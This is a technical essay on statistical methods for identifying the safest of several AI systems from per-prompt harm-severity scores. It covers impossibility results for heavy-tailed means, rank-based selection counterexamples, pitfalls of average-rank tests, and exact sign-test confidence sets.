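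The proof makes a large change to the mean by altering prompts that a sample is unlikely to include. Suppose A's mean severity is 1 higher than B's, and a test detects this in 80% of evaluations of 1,000 prompts each. Now suppose B does far more harm on one prompt in 100,000, so that the loss difference there, A minus B, is −99,999. The two means are now equal, so a valid 5% test should reject at most 5% of the time. But 99% of evaluations contain none of the altered prompts, so their results don't change, and the test still rejects at least 79% of the time. Making the altered prompts rarer and more harmful brings this figure arbitrarily close to 80%.

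This argument does not rely on heavy tails. Müller points out that the impossibility remains even if all moments exist, so assuming a finite variance does not remove it. For any one population with a finite variance, the t-test's error rate approaches 5% as prompts accumulate, but no number of prompts is large enough to bring it close to 5% for all such populations at once.

The same construction limits any set meant to contain the system with the lowest mean harm. Suppose a procedure for 20 systems retains the lowest-mean system with probability at least 95% in every population with finite means. Now suppose we alter a tiny share of prompts so that the other 19 systems do enough harm there to raise their means above that of the worst system. The worst system now has the lowest mean, so the procedure must retain it with probability at least 95%. Almost every sample misses the altered prompts,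 so the procedure must retain that system just as often in the original population. The same argument applies to each of the 20 systems, so the retained set must contain at least 19 of them on average, however far apart their true means are.

Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, cite the theorem to support the same conclusion about confidence sets for minimizers in general. A guarantee at a fixed sample size is generally impossible without strong restrictions on the possible distributions, so they prove a large-sample guarantee instead.

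Knowing that severities cannot be negative lets an evaluator establish that a system's mean harm is high, but not that it is low. The evaluator can get a lower confidence bound for the mean by replacing every severity above 100 with 100, which can only reduce the mean, and then using methods for bounded scores. Chen aims to show in a set of notes that no nontrivial upper confidence bound exists, even when severities cannot be negative. Eliminating a system requires a lower bound on its mean and an upper bound on a rival's, because the evaluator must show that its mean is higher.

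A known maximum score removes the obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 5, altering one prompt in 100,000 moves a mean by at most 0.00004. The share of prompts on which one system beats another also moves by at most 1 in 100,000, even if severity has no limit. The theorem therefore does not rule out exact guarantees for pairwise wins. This is the main theoretical argument for ranks, although the guarantee would apply to a different definition of "safest".

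### What the remedies assume

Every method for unbounded means has to exclude some populations. Romano and Wolf assume that the observations are independent draws from one population whose tails are regular enough for averages to approach a stable distribution with an exponent above 1. The evaluator does not need to know the exponent.

Romano and Wolf prefer subsampling, which computes the t-statistic on many small subsets of the data, say 50 prompts out of 1,000, each time measuring the subset's average against the full average. The distribution of these t-statistics gives the critical value. Each subset contains distinct prompts, so it is a genuine small sample from the population, unlike a bootstrap table, which repeats rows. The subset size must grow with the sample size, but more slowly. Romano and Wolf choose it by looking for a range of sizes over which the resulting interval hardly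 changes, a rule they describe as heuristic.

In their simulations with one-tailed power laws, the symmetric version of subsampling raised coverage from 68% to 88% at an exponent of 1.5, and from 24% to 61% at 1.1. These are large improvements, but coverage is still below 95%. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, also report that subsampling methods give much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap. With wider intervals, a model confidence set eliminates fewer systems.

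Ibragimov and Müller propose a simpler test in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*. An evaluator divides the prompts into a few groups, averages the loss difference within each group and applies an ordinary t-test to the group averages. With eight groups, the test has seven degrees of freedom. The method relies on a result by Bakirov and Székely that a two-sided t-test at the 5% level remains valid for independent normal observations with unequal variances. The result extends to mixtures of normal distributions with different variances, which include every symmetric stable distribution. A one-sided 5% test is valid with up to 14 groups.

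The group averages must therefore be independent and centred on the true mean, with a distribution that is approximately normal or a mixture of such normals. Balanced heavy tails satisfy the last condition, but the one-sided tail from a single catastrophic system does not. Using few groups also reduces power. For independent data with equal variances, the largest loss relative to a test that uses the true variance is 32 percentage points with four groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16.

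Müller's own test models the tails explicitly, treating the eight largest and eight smallest observations as draws from approximately Pareto tails (power laws in the heavy-tailed case) and the average of the rest as normal. It needs at least 50 independent observations and a finite variance. The main risk is that the extremes in the sample may not represent those outside it. For example, a sample of 1,000 harmless responses doesn't show a separate failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

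Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator replace the ordinary average with a more robust estimate of the mean. Median-of-means splits the prompts into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme score can distort only one block. Catoni's estimator uses all the prompts together, but an extreme score's influence grows only logarithmically with its size. If the variance is finite, both have error bounds like those for normal data. For n prompts whose scores have standard deviation σ, the general error bound for an ordinary average is σ/√(nδ), where δ is the allowed chance of exceeding the bound. The bound for the robust estimators is a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.1%, 1/√δ is about 32, while √(log(1/δ)) is about 2.6. The difference matters when an evaluator compares many systems and needs a small δ for each.

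These bounds are useful in practice only with an upper limit on σ, and Chen notes that the theorem's argument also rules out deriving a limit on the variance from the data alone. In the example of the rare disaster, σ for system A is about 1,000. With ten blocks of 100 prompts, median-of-means gives 1 whether the sample contains one disaster or none. The estimate is stable because a single extreme block does not change the median, even when that block contains the most important score. The true mean is about 11, and this error of 10 is well within the guarantee because σ/√n is about 32.

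### Sample splitting and self-normalization

The split-sample test of Kim and Ramdas still uses the ordinary t-test. To test system r, they use the first half of the prompts to pick its strongest-looking rival, which is the one with the lowest average severity or, in a noise-adjusted version, the one that beats r by the most standard deviations. On the other half, they subtract the rival's average loss from r's and divide the difference by its standard error, computed on the same half. At the 5% level, they eliminate r if this ratio exceeds 1.645.

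If r has the lowest mean, its expected loss difference is zero or less against every rival, so picking the wrong rival can weaken the test but not invalidate it. The choice uses none of the prompts in the testing half, so the test is an ordinary comparison of two systems. Without the split, the evaluator would tend to pick the rival that had benefited most from chance on the test prompts. With 19 independent comparisons at the 5% level, at least one would reject by chance 62% of the time.

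Dividing by a standard error computed from the same prompts, called self-normalization, puts every rival on a common scale. The critical value is 1.645 however many systems are compared, and the evaluator doesn't need a bootstrap or an estimate of the correlations between systems.

The condition on the tails, slightly more than a finite variance, has an exact form. Let W be the loss difference minus its mean, σ its standard deviation and n the number of prompts in the testing half. The theorem requires the following quantity to approach zero as n grows:

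M = E[(W²/σ²) · min(1, |W|/(σ√n))].

M is large when much of the variance comes from differences around σ√n or larger, so that a single prompt could dominate the test. The statistic's distribution differs from the normal one by at most a constant times M. For any one population with a finite variance, M approaches zero as n grows. Kim and Ramdas also require this convergence to be uniform over all the populations under consideration, which excludes the constructions of Bahadur and Savage. For A and B in the rare-disaster example, M is close to 1 with 500 testing prompts, so the bound is uninformative. M falls to about 0.1 only with a million prompts.

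Their robust variants pick the rival using median-of-means or Catoni's estimator, which helps the test find a strong rival when a few extreme scores distort the averages. Assuming only finite variance, the smallest gap these variants can detect is within a constant factor of the smallest that any valid test can detect. However, the block count for median-of-means is hard to choose, and preliminary simulations showed no consistent gain over the original test.

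The robust step does not improve validity, because the testing half still uses an ordinary average and standard error. Splitting also leaves fewer prompts in which a disaster could appear. With 500 of the 1,000 prompts in the testing half, the rare prompt is absent from that half 95% of the time. B then does worse than A by exactly 1 on every testing prompt, and both the original test and its robust variants eliminate B even though it has the lower mean.

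## Pooled-rank selection and its counterexamples

In the 1960s statisticians tried to build shortlists by replacing the averages in Gupta's selection rule with ranks. The resulting rules can be used with any tail, but their guarantee can fail because of the other systems in the comparison.

### Gupta's rule and its worst case

Applied to severities, Gupta's rule retains every system whose average severity is within a margin d of the lowest. The margin must be large enough that the rule retains the safest system with probability at least P*, say 95%, whatever the true means are. If systems tie for safest, the guarantee covers only the one labelled best, which amounts to pointwise coverage.

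To set d, an evaluator needs the least favourable configuration, the arrangement of true values that makes correct selection least likely. A margin that achieves P* there achieves at least P* everywhere. For averages, Gupta and Panchapakesan show that this configuration is a tie among all the systems. Making one rival more harmful raises only that rival's average, so it cannot make the safest system less likely to stay within the margin.

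Suppose there are k systems and n prompts, and the averages are independent and normal with standard deviation σ/√n. The margin is then d = uσ/√n, where u solves

∫ Φ(x + u)^(k−1) φ(x) dx = P*,

and Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. For P* = 95%, u is 2.33 for two systems, 2.71 for three and 3.42 for ten. With ten systems, 500 prompts and σ = 1, the margin is 0.15. If all ten are equally safe, the rule retains 9.5 of them on average, the most it ever retains on average in this model.

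### Replacing averages with ranks

Lehmann proposed a rank-based method in 1963 for picking the best populations outright. Bartlett and Govindarajulu adapted the idea to Gupta's shortlists, and Gupta and McDonald studied three such rules in 1970. The evaluator ranks all kn severities together from lowest to highest, sums each system's ranks, and retains the systems whose sums are close enough to the lowest.

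*Locally Optimal Subset Selection Procedures Based on Ranks* (Gupta and Huang, 1977) explains the appeal of pooled ranks. If all the systems share one distribution, the distribution of their ranks does not depend on which one it is. An evaluator can therefore calculate the margin for a complete tie without knowing anything about the tails. In large samples, the margin for a system's average position is u/√(12n) of the length of the list. For ten systems and 500 prompts, that is 4.4% of the list, whether severities stop at 5 or have infinite variance.

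This margin is correct only if a complete tie is still the worst case. The argument that establishes this for averages does not apply to pooled ranks, because making one system more harmful changes the ranks of the others.

### The counterexamples of Rizvi and Woodworth

In *On Selection Procedures Based on Ranks* (1968 report; published as a paper in 1970), Rizvi and Woodworth showed that the complete tie is not always the worst case. They also refuted the corresponding claim for rules that pick the best populations outright. Their results corrected earlier works, including Woodworth's own *An Extension of a Result of Lehmann on the Asymptotic Efficiency* (1965).

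Lehmann supplied one of the counterexamples. Three systems answer two prompts each, and the evaluator picks the one with the best rank sum. Each response's severity falls in a narrow mild range or a narrow severe range, and the safest system's ranges lie just below those of its two rivals. If one rival becomes slightly worse, it falls behind the other, which moves up the pooled ranking. The safest system gains no places because it was already ahead of both rivals within each range. When each response has a 30% probability of being mild, this change lowers the chance of picking the safest system by about 3 percentage points.

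The third counterexample applies to Gupta's kind of shortlist. In one version, two systems tie for safest. Half of each one's severities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the other half between 2 and 102. Every other system has the same distribution shifted up by 1, so its milder half lies between 1.5 and 2.

Those milder responses all fall between the safest systems' mild and severe ones. When one of the safest systems gives a severe response instead of a mild one, it therefore falls behind all of those responses as well. Each inferior system makes this jump in rank larger, so the rank sums of the two safest systems differ more by chance. The variance of that difference is about 1.2 times its value in a complete tie with three systems, and about 1.6 times with ten.

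Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on the target probability P*. With ten systems, the margin allows for nine close rivals, but in a large sample only one rival here is close, so the margin is wider than that one rival requires. A margin meant to retain the labelled system 95% of the time retains it about 97% of the time, and one meant for 99% achieves slightly more than 99%. As P* approaches 1, the extra width matters less and the extra variance matters more. A margin meant for 99.9% achieves about 99.8%, so the rule drops the labelled system almost twice as often as intended.

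Although this shortfall is small enough that an evaluator who wants 95% might ignore it, the example invalidates the proof that the rule works at any confidence level, since a different arrangement could produce a larger shortfall. The example is also a pure location model, in which the systems' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a constant shift. Ranks ought to do well there, because the mean, the median and stochastic dominance all agree on which systems are safest. The problem isn't limited to unusual two-part distributions either. For rules that pick the best populations outright, Rizvi and Woodworth obtain a similar failure with the logistic distribution, a smooth bell curve, for any number of systems from three up.

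### Ranking within each prompt

A single list suits systems that answer separate samples of prompts. When all the systems answer the same prompts, a single list mixes into the ranks the fact that some prompts are more dangerous for every system. Ranking the systems separately on each prompt, as in the toy table, removes these differences between prompts. Statisticians call the shared-prompt design a two-way layout, with prompts as blocks.

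*Robust Selection Procedures Based on Vector Ranks* (Lee and Dudewicz, 1981) studies rules of this kind. In a complete tie, the difference between two systems' ranks on one prompt has variance k(k + 1)/6. Gupta's margin for average ranks is then u√(k(k + 1)/(12n)), which is 0.46 of a rank for ten systems and 500 prompts.

Discarding the sizes of the severities loses little efficiency. In their calculations for ten systems, a rule based on ranks within prompts needs about 15% more prompts than a rule based on averages if the errors are normal. If the errors follow the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the rule based on averages needs 36% more prompts than the rank rule.

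However, ranking within prompts does not restore the guarantee. McDonald showed in 1972 that a complete tie is not the worst case for one of his shortlist rules, and Lee and Dudewicz adapted the counterexamples of Rizvi and Woodworth to rules that pick the best systems. For three systems and two prompts, Lee and Dudewicz found that the largest relative loss in the chance of a correct choice was 3.1%, a drop from 74.4% to 72.1%. They concluded that assuming the standard configuration may not be unreasonable, and called for more study.

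In their model, the systems' errors are independent apart from the shared danger of the prompt. Without that independence, the damage can be much larger, even at the 95% level. Suppose a coin toss on each prompt decides which of systems A and B has severity 0 and which has severity 3, while eight other systems score at random between 1.9 and 2.1. A and B tie for the lowest mean, 1.5. On every prompt one of them ranks first and the other tenth, so the difference between their ranks has variance 81, but the margin allows for only 18.3.

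With 500 prompts, the rule retains A in about 86% of samples instead of 95%. Defining "safest" as having the lowest average rank does not help, because all ten systems then tie at 5.5 and A still belongs to the safest set. Adding prompts does not help either, because the margin and the chance variation shrink at the same rate. AI systems with different safeguards could plausibly fail on complementary prompts, though perhaps less perfectly than in this example.

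These rules remain in use. Alsaeed (2024), in *Some Contributions to the Theory and Applications of Nonparametric Subset Selection Procedures*, applied them to American road-death rates, with states as the systems and years as the prompts. McDonald and Alsaeed (2024) calculated the distribution that determines the margin for three populations and two blocks.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Machine-learning researchers often compare algorithms by ranking them within each dataset, so they face the same problem. They usually start with the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. For average ranks R(1) to R(k), its statistic is

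12n/(k(k + 1)) · [R(1)² + … + R(k)² − k(k + 1)²/4].

In the toy table all three average ranks are 2, so the statistic is zero.

If the Friedman test rejects equality, the Nemenyi test compares each pair of algorithms. As *MARS* (2026) describes it, two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks differ by at least q√(k(k + 1)/(6n)), where q depends on the number of algorithms. For k = 10 systems and n = 500 prompts, this critical difference is about 0.61 at the 5% level. *PoolBench* (2026) used the test to compare 19 ways of summarizing a language model's internal representations, and reported significant differences for 77 of the 171 pairs.

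Average ranks depend on the whole pool, so the result of comparing two algorithms can depend on which others the researcher included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) illustrate this in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* with five algorithms and 20 datasets.

| Datasets | Accuracy (%), from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | A 50, C 55, D 60, E 65, B 80 |
| 11 to 20 | C 45, B 50, A 80, D 85, E 90 |

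A and B each win on ten datasets by the same amount, so comparing those two alone gives a p-value of 1. When all five in the pool are ranked from 1 for the least accurate to 5 for the most accurate, A's average rank is 2 and B's is 3.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical value of about 1.4, so the difference is significant. The gap arises because C, D and E all lie between A and B when B wins, but none of them does when A wins.

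The pool can also hide a real difference between two systems. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms whose normally distributed scores had means 1.5 standard deviations apart, together with three far better ones. Over 20 datasets, a sign test, which counts the wins of one algorithm over the other, detected the difference 94% of the time, while the test on average ranks detected it 4.6% of the time. The three better algorithms never ranked between the other two, so they did not widen the gap in average rank, but they raised the critical value by a factor of √5.

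The same reversals occurred with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 datasets, in a pool of four algorithms. The test statistic was 3.06, above the critical value of 2.64. When they replaced one of the other two algorithms, the statistic fell to 2.46 and the difference was no longer significant. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of the other two algorithms.

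A developer could benefit from this dependence, perhaps unintentionally. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that a researcher who enters weaker variants of a new algorithm widens its lead over a rival. Suppose a developer enters a system with four weaker variants, and the system and its rival each beat the other on half of the prompts. When the rival wins, it ranks first and the developer's system second. When the developer's system wins, its variants fill the next four places and the rival ranks sixth. The developer's system therefore has an average rank of 1.5 and the rival 3.5, although they are tied head to head. With 500 prompts, Gupta's margin for six systems is only 0.26, so a rule based on average ranks would eliminate the rival.

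### Repairs

One repair keeps the pooled ranks but compares each system's rank sum with a fixed threshold instead of with the best system's. Gupta and Panchapakesan report that a complete tie is the worst case for this rule if the populations are independent and ordered by stochastic dominance. Making a rival more harmful can only improve the safest system's rank sum, which alone determines whether the rule retains that system. But the threshold settles near the average rank as the number of prompts grows. With ten clearly separated and evenly spaced systems, the rule therefore retains at least about five, however much data the evaluator collects.

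Puri and Puri instead restricted their guarantee to cases in which the true values of the best and worst populations differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore halves the permitted difference. Rizvi and Woodworth objected that this condition is hard to apply in practice. An evaluator would have to know beforehand that all the systems were almost equally safe.

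A third repair replaces rank sums with Hodges–Lehmann estimates, which are robust estimates of how far apart two systems are. For each pair of systems, the evaluator computes the loss difference on every prompt and takes the median of the pairwise averages of those differences. A system's score is the average of its estimates over its rivals. Tamura (1975), in *Nonparametric Selection Procedures in Two-Way Layouts*, credits Randles with using these estimates in 1970 to remove the worst-case difficulty, and proves a version for systems that share the same prompts. The argument that worked for averages works here too, because adding 1 to all of a system's severities moves its score relative to every rival by exactly 1 and leaves the gaps among the rivals unchanged.

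Tamura's rule selects a fixed number of systems and requires the best to lead the rest by a stated amount. Leu's *Contributions to Multiple Decision Theory* develops subset selection rules from the same estimates. Sen and Puri's *On Some Selection Procedures in Two-Way Layouts* calculates how much data a wider family of such estimates needs. In large samples, the Hodges–Lehmann version needs at most about 16% more prompts than averages do, and it needs fewer for many non-normal distributions.

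These results assume that each severity is the sum of a system effect, a prompt effect and an error, and that the errors behave alike for all systems. Rare catastrophes violate that assumption. In the earlier rare-disaster example, the estimated difference between A and B is −1 even if the sample contains the disaster, so the method favours A, the system with the higher mean. Lee and Dudewicz add that such estimates are unavailable when scores give only an order, as many severity scales do. Ranks within prompts can still be computed for such scores, but they may not achieve P*.

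Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms without average ranks, by testing each pair separately and correcting for the number of pairs. They suggest the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the differences between two algorithms. The signed-rank test is usually more powerful but assumes that those differences are symmetrically distributed. On their real data, the signed-rank test comparing two versions of naive Bayes gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other algorithms were in the pool. Hsu's 1981 selection rules apply the same principle to shortlists. They rank only two systems at a time, so a third system cannot change how those two compare.

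## When pairwise comparisons can certify the safest system

Comparing systems two at a time prevents third systems from distorting the result. It also allows an exact guarantee that does not need a finite variance or even a finite mean. The guarantee applies to a safest system, defined as one for which, against each rival, the prompts in the whole population where it has the higher severity do not outnumber those where it has the lower. Two systems can both be safest if each has the higher severity on half of the prompts where they differ.

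If we treat prompts as voters and systems as candidates, such a system is a weak Condorcet winner. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) defines this as a candidate who wins or ties every pairwise comparison. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies the idea to AI leaderboards, with tasks as the voters.

### The sign-test set

With k systems and an allowed error of α, the procedure takes these steps for each system:

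1. Pick a rival and discard the prompts on which the two severities are equal. Let m be the number of discordant prompts that remain, and let w be the system's losses, the prompts on which it has the higher severity.
2. Calculate the probability that m tosses of a fair coin give at least w heads. This is the p-value of a one-sided sign test, [C(m, w) + C(m, w + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m, where C(m, w) is the number of ways to choose w prompts from m.
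3. Repeat this for every other rival, and drop the system if any of the k − 1 p-values is α/(k − 1) or less.

To prove the guarantee, take a safest system and one rival, and suppose the evaluator draws the prompts independently from the population. On each prompt the system loses with probability u and wins with probability v, and u is at most v because the system is safest. On a discordant prompt, the chance of a loss is therefore u/(u + v), which is at most one half. Whatever the number of discordant prompts, the losses are distributed like heads from a coin that lands heads at most half the time, so the test rejects with probability at most α/(k − 1). The evaluator drops the system only if at least one of its k − 1 tests rejects, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the tests' bounds, which is α. Each safest system therefore survives with probability at least 1 − α.

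The proof uses only the direction of each difference, so it holds however heavy the tails of the severities are. The tests are correlated because they share prompts, but the sum of their error probabilities still bounds the probability of at least one error. No test depends on an earlier elimination, so the gap in the proofs of Hansen and colleagues does not arise. The proof does require independent prompts, so it does not cover prompts that paraphrase a single template.

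With five systems and α = 5%, the threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A system that loses all of its discordant prompts against a rival is eliminated if there are at least seven, because 1/2^7 = 0.0078 is below the threshold and 1/2^6 = 0.0156 is above it. With ten discordant prompts, it must lose at least nine to be eliminated. The probability of at least nine heads in ten fair coin tosses is 11/1,024, or 0.0107, while the probability of at least eight is 0.0547.

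| Discordant prompts | Losses needed to eliminate | Share of discordant prompts | Probability if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | impossible | – | – |
| 7 | 7 | 100% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 34 | 68% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 62 | 62% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 276 | 55% | 1.1% |

The requirement grows slowly with the number of systems. Nine one-sided discordant prompts are enough for 20 systems, and 11 are enough for 100.

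When scores are yes or no, the sign test is the same as McNemar's test, which is common in language-model evaluation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, computes the test exactly when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and otherwise uses a chi-squared approximation. The approximation can reverse a close decision. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the formula (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. For nine losses and one win, this gives 4.9, or a one-sided p-value of 0.0134. Because this is just above the threshold of 0.0125, the evaluator would retain a system that the exact test eliminates.

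With pairwise comparisons, a developer cannot use weak entries to eliminate a good system. In the earlier example of a developer who enters four weaker variants, the rival still wins half of its discordant prompts against the developer's main system, so the variants do not count against it. However, the extra entries lower the threshold from 5% to 1%, which makes every system harder to eliminate, so a developer could use them to protect a poor system.

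The guarantee so far is pointwise, meaning it applies to each tied system separately. With five tied systems, it ensures only a 75% chance that all of them survive. For uniform coverage, the evaluator can divide α by the number of ordered pairs, k(k − 1). With five systems and α = 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.0025. If every discordant prompt favors the same system, eliminating the other requires nine such prompts instead of seven.

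### Related methods for forecasts, polls and ranks

In 1995, Diebold and Mariano proposed sign and signed-rank tests for comparing two forecasts, alongside their better-known test of average losses. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, note that the sign test checks whether the median loss difference is zero, which differs from checking whether the two median losses are equal. The test requires independent observations, but their distribution may change from one to the next. The sign-test set extends this comparison from two forecasts to k systems, with a one-sided hypothesis and a correction for the number of rivals.

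The closest precedent is *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), which ranks political parties by their support in polls where each respondent names one party. To compare two parties, it uses only the respondents who named either one, just as the sign test ignores tied prompts. The split between the two is then binomial, and the p-value has the same formula as above. The paper combines the tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, or with Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold after each rejection. The resulting confidence sets have guaranteed coverage at any sample size, including when parties tie.

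The exact method can give narrow sets. Among 234 respondents in Greater Melbourne, it placed the Greens only at rank 4, while the bootstrap allowed ranks 3 to 7. In other territories the bootstrap sets were sometimes slightly smaller. Holm's method would not shrink the sign-test set, because one rejection is enough to remove a system and Holm's first threshold is also α/(k − 1). Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, trace the use of that level for ranks to a step-down procedure that Holm published in 2013.

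*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) treats the more general problem of ranking populations by a true value, such as a mean. It computes confidence intervals for the differences between populations, wide enough that with 95% probability they all contain the true differences, and counts how many lie entirely above zero and how many entirely below. One example ranks five American commuting zones by how far children from poorer families move up the income distribution. Trenton is clearly below Linton and clearly above Albany, but its intervals against the other two zones include zero, so its rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

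Mogstad and colleagues also construct a set that contains the best populations, including all those tied for best. They keep comparing the remaining systems with the eliminated ones, which is the repair described earlier for the procedure of Hansen and colleagues. In the commuting-zone example, the 95% set for the single best zone contains only Linton, but the set for the top two contains four zones.

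Their coverage holds only in large samples. For means, it also requires a uniform integrability condition, which prevents rare extreme values from dominating the averages. They also show that if an evaluator resamples the data many times, ranks the populations each time and reports the range of ranks, that range covers the true rank too rarely when more than two populations tie. Its coverage approaches zero as the number of tied populations grows.

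An evaluator could apply the bootstrap to pairwise wins by replacing each difference in means with the share of prompts lost minus the share won. These shares are bounded, so heavy tails would not be a problem, and the critical value would account for the correlations between tests instead of being set for the worst case. The evaluator would lose the exact guarantee, which matters most when there are few discordant prompts. In simulations by Bazylik and colleagues, the version of the bootstrap that divides by standard errors sometimes fell below its nominal coverage in small samples.

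Kim and Ramdas's sample splitting also avoids the correction, and it keeps the sign test exact. The evaluator picks a rival on one half of the prompts, then runs a single sign test on the other half at the full 5% level. Five one-sided discordant prompts in the testing half are enough, however many systems there are. With five systems, splitting wastes data, because the unsplit method needs only seven such prompts from the whole sample. With 1,000 systems, the unsplit method needs 15, so splitting can help.

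### Ties and zero scores

Safety tests often produce mostly zeros, because most systems handle most prompts harmlessly. When two systems both score zero on a prompt, they tie, and the sign test discards ties. An evaluation with 500 prompts can therefore contain only a handful of comparisons that the test can use.

Suppose system A responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and system B to 3%, never to the same ones, and all harmful responses are equally severe. In 500 prompts, about 20 are discordant, meaning that exactly one system responds harmfully, and B loses about 15 of them. With five systems in the comparison, A eliminates B only if B loses at least 16 of 20 discordant prompts. Although B responds harmfully three times as often as A, this happens only 41% of the time when exactly 20 prompts are discordant.

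If A never fails and B fails on 1% of prompts, B must fail seven times before a comparison with A can eliminate it. The evaluator needs nearly 1,200 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing seven failures, or nearly 12,000 if B fails on one prompt in 1,000. With fewer prompts, most systems stay in the retained set for lack of evidence against them.

The shortage of harmful responses causes this problem, rather than the ties. For a given gap between losses and wins, more ties make the gap easier to detect. Suppose B loses on ten more prompts than it wins. The p-value is 0.001 if it loses ten and wins none, but 0.18 if it loses 55 and wins 45. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models and their compressed versions, which agree on the large majority of test items. The difference between their scores therefore varies much less than it would if the two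 had answered separate sets of items.

Counting half of the ties as losses can hide strong evidence against B. If B has 20 losses, no wins and 480 ties, the sign test drops the ties and gives a p-value of about one in a million. Splitting the ties evenly gives B 260 losses out of 500, well short of the 276 that the table requires.

When ties are common, a test of the median loss difference can also miss a large imbalance between losses and wins. If A loses to B on 39% of prompts, wins on 1% and ties on 60%, the median loss difference is zero even though A loses 39 of every 40 prompts that aren't tied. The hypothesis for the sign-test set therefore compares how often A loses with how often it wins, instead of using the median.

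### Cycles

Pairwise wins do not always identify a safest system, as the toy table showed. The same cycle arises in a whole population if three kinds of prompt are equally common and the systems rank, from least to most harmful, ABC on the first, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. Each system then loses to one rival on two-thirds of prompts, so none is safest and the coverage guarantee is vacuous.

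In this situation the sign-test set usually becomes empty, whereas the procedure of Hansen and colleagues always keeps at least one system. With three systems and 300 discordant prompts, the evaluator drops any system that loses at least 168 of them to one rival. Here each system loses about 200 to one rival, so the evaluator almost always drops all three. If a safest system exists, the evaluator drops it with probability at most 5%, so an empty set is evidence at the 5% level that no system is safest by pairwise wins.

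A cycle matters only if it leaves no system unbeaten. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), which studies how to find the best option through repeated pairwise contests, notes that a Condorcet winner can exist while other options form a cycle. It also distinguishes this winner from the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats both B and C on 51% of prompts, while B beats C on 90%. A is the safest system by pairwise wins, but B has a higher average win rate, 69.5% against A's 51%, because it beats C so often.

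Theory does not settle how common cycles should be. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that when there are many voters, each equally likely to hold any order of preference, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of candidates grows. Real prompts are unlikely to resemble such voters, since a system with good safeguards should do well on many of them. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that, depending on how the orders are distributed, the probability can take any value from a minimum well below that of the equally likely case up to 1.

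The evidence on cycles among language models is mixed. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each vote came from a set of three metrics, which could include response time and length as well as accuracy. These metrics reward different qualities, so they can be expected to disagree. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four models under 45 scoring policies and found no cycles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the majority against each of the other three. Neither result shows how often cycles occur when each prompt counts as one vote on severity.

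A judge who compares two responses at a time can produce a cycle, rating A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Numerical severity scores for a single prompt cannot do this, because numbers are ordered. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, address such inconsistencies, including cases where A ties with B and B with C but A does not tie with C. They create variants of each prompt and filter out inconsistent patterns before ranking the models. In a safety evaluation, this filtering could change the population of prompts to which the conclusion applies, especially if judges contradict themselves more often on difficult cases.

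### When the safest system also has the lowest mean

An evaluator who cares about average harm can still use the sign-test set under certain conditions. Suppose each severity is the sum of a fixed level for the system, a danger shared by all systems on that prompt, and an error. Suppose also that the errors are exchangeable, meaning swapping any two systems' errors leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The difference between two systems' errors is then symmetric around zero, even if the errors themselves are skewed and heavy-tailed.

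The system with the lower level therefore wins at least as many prompts as it loses against its rival. If the mean severity is finite, the systems rank in the same order by mean as by level. The system with the lowest mean is thus among the safest, and the sign-test set retains it with probability at least 1 − α, even if the variance is infinite. But the safest set may contain other systems. For example, if the errors of two systems always differ by exactly 10 in one direction or the other, a system whose level is 1 higher still wins half the prompts.

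The same argument works when systems differ by a scale factor. Suppose each severity is positive and is the product of a system's factor, a shared danger and an exchangeable error. Taking logarithms turns the factors into shifts and leaves every pairwise win unchanged. For example, suppose two systems have independent power-law severities with tail exponent 1.5, and one system's scale is 10% larger. The safer system wins on about 57% of prompts. At a threshold of 0.0125, the sign test needs roughly 550 prompts to have an 80% chance of eliminating the worse system. The usual t-test has no such guarantee because the variance is infinite.

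These conditions are unnecessary when scores are yes-or-no. The share of prompts where only A fails, minus the share where only B fails, equals the difference between their failure rates. The safest system by pairwise wins is therefore the one with the lowest mean, and cycles are impossible.

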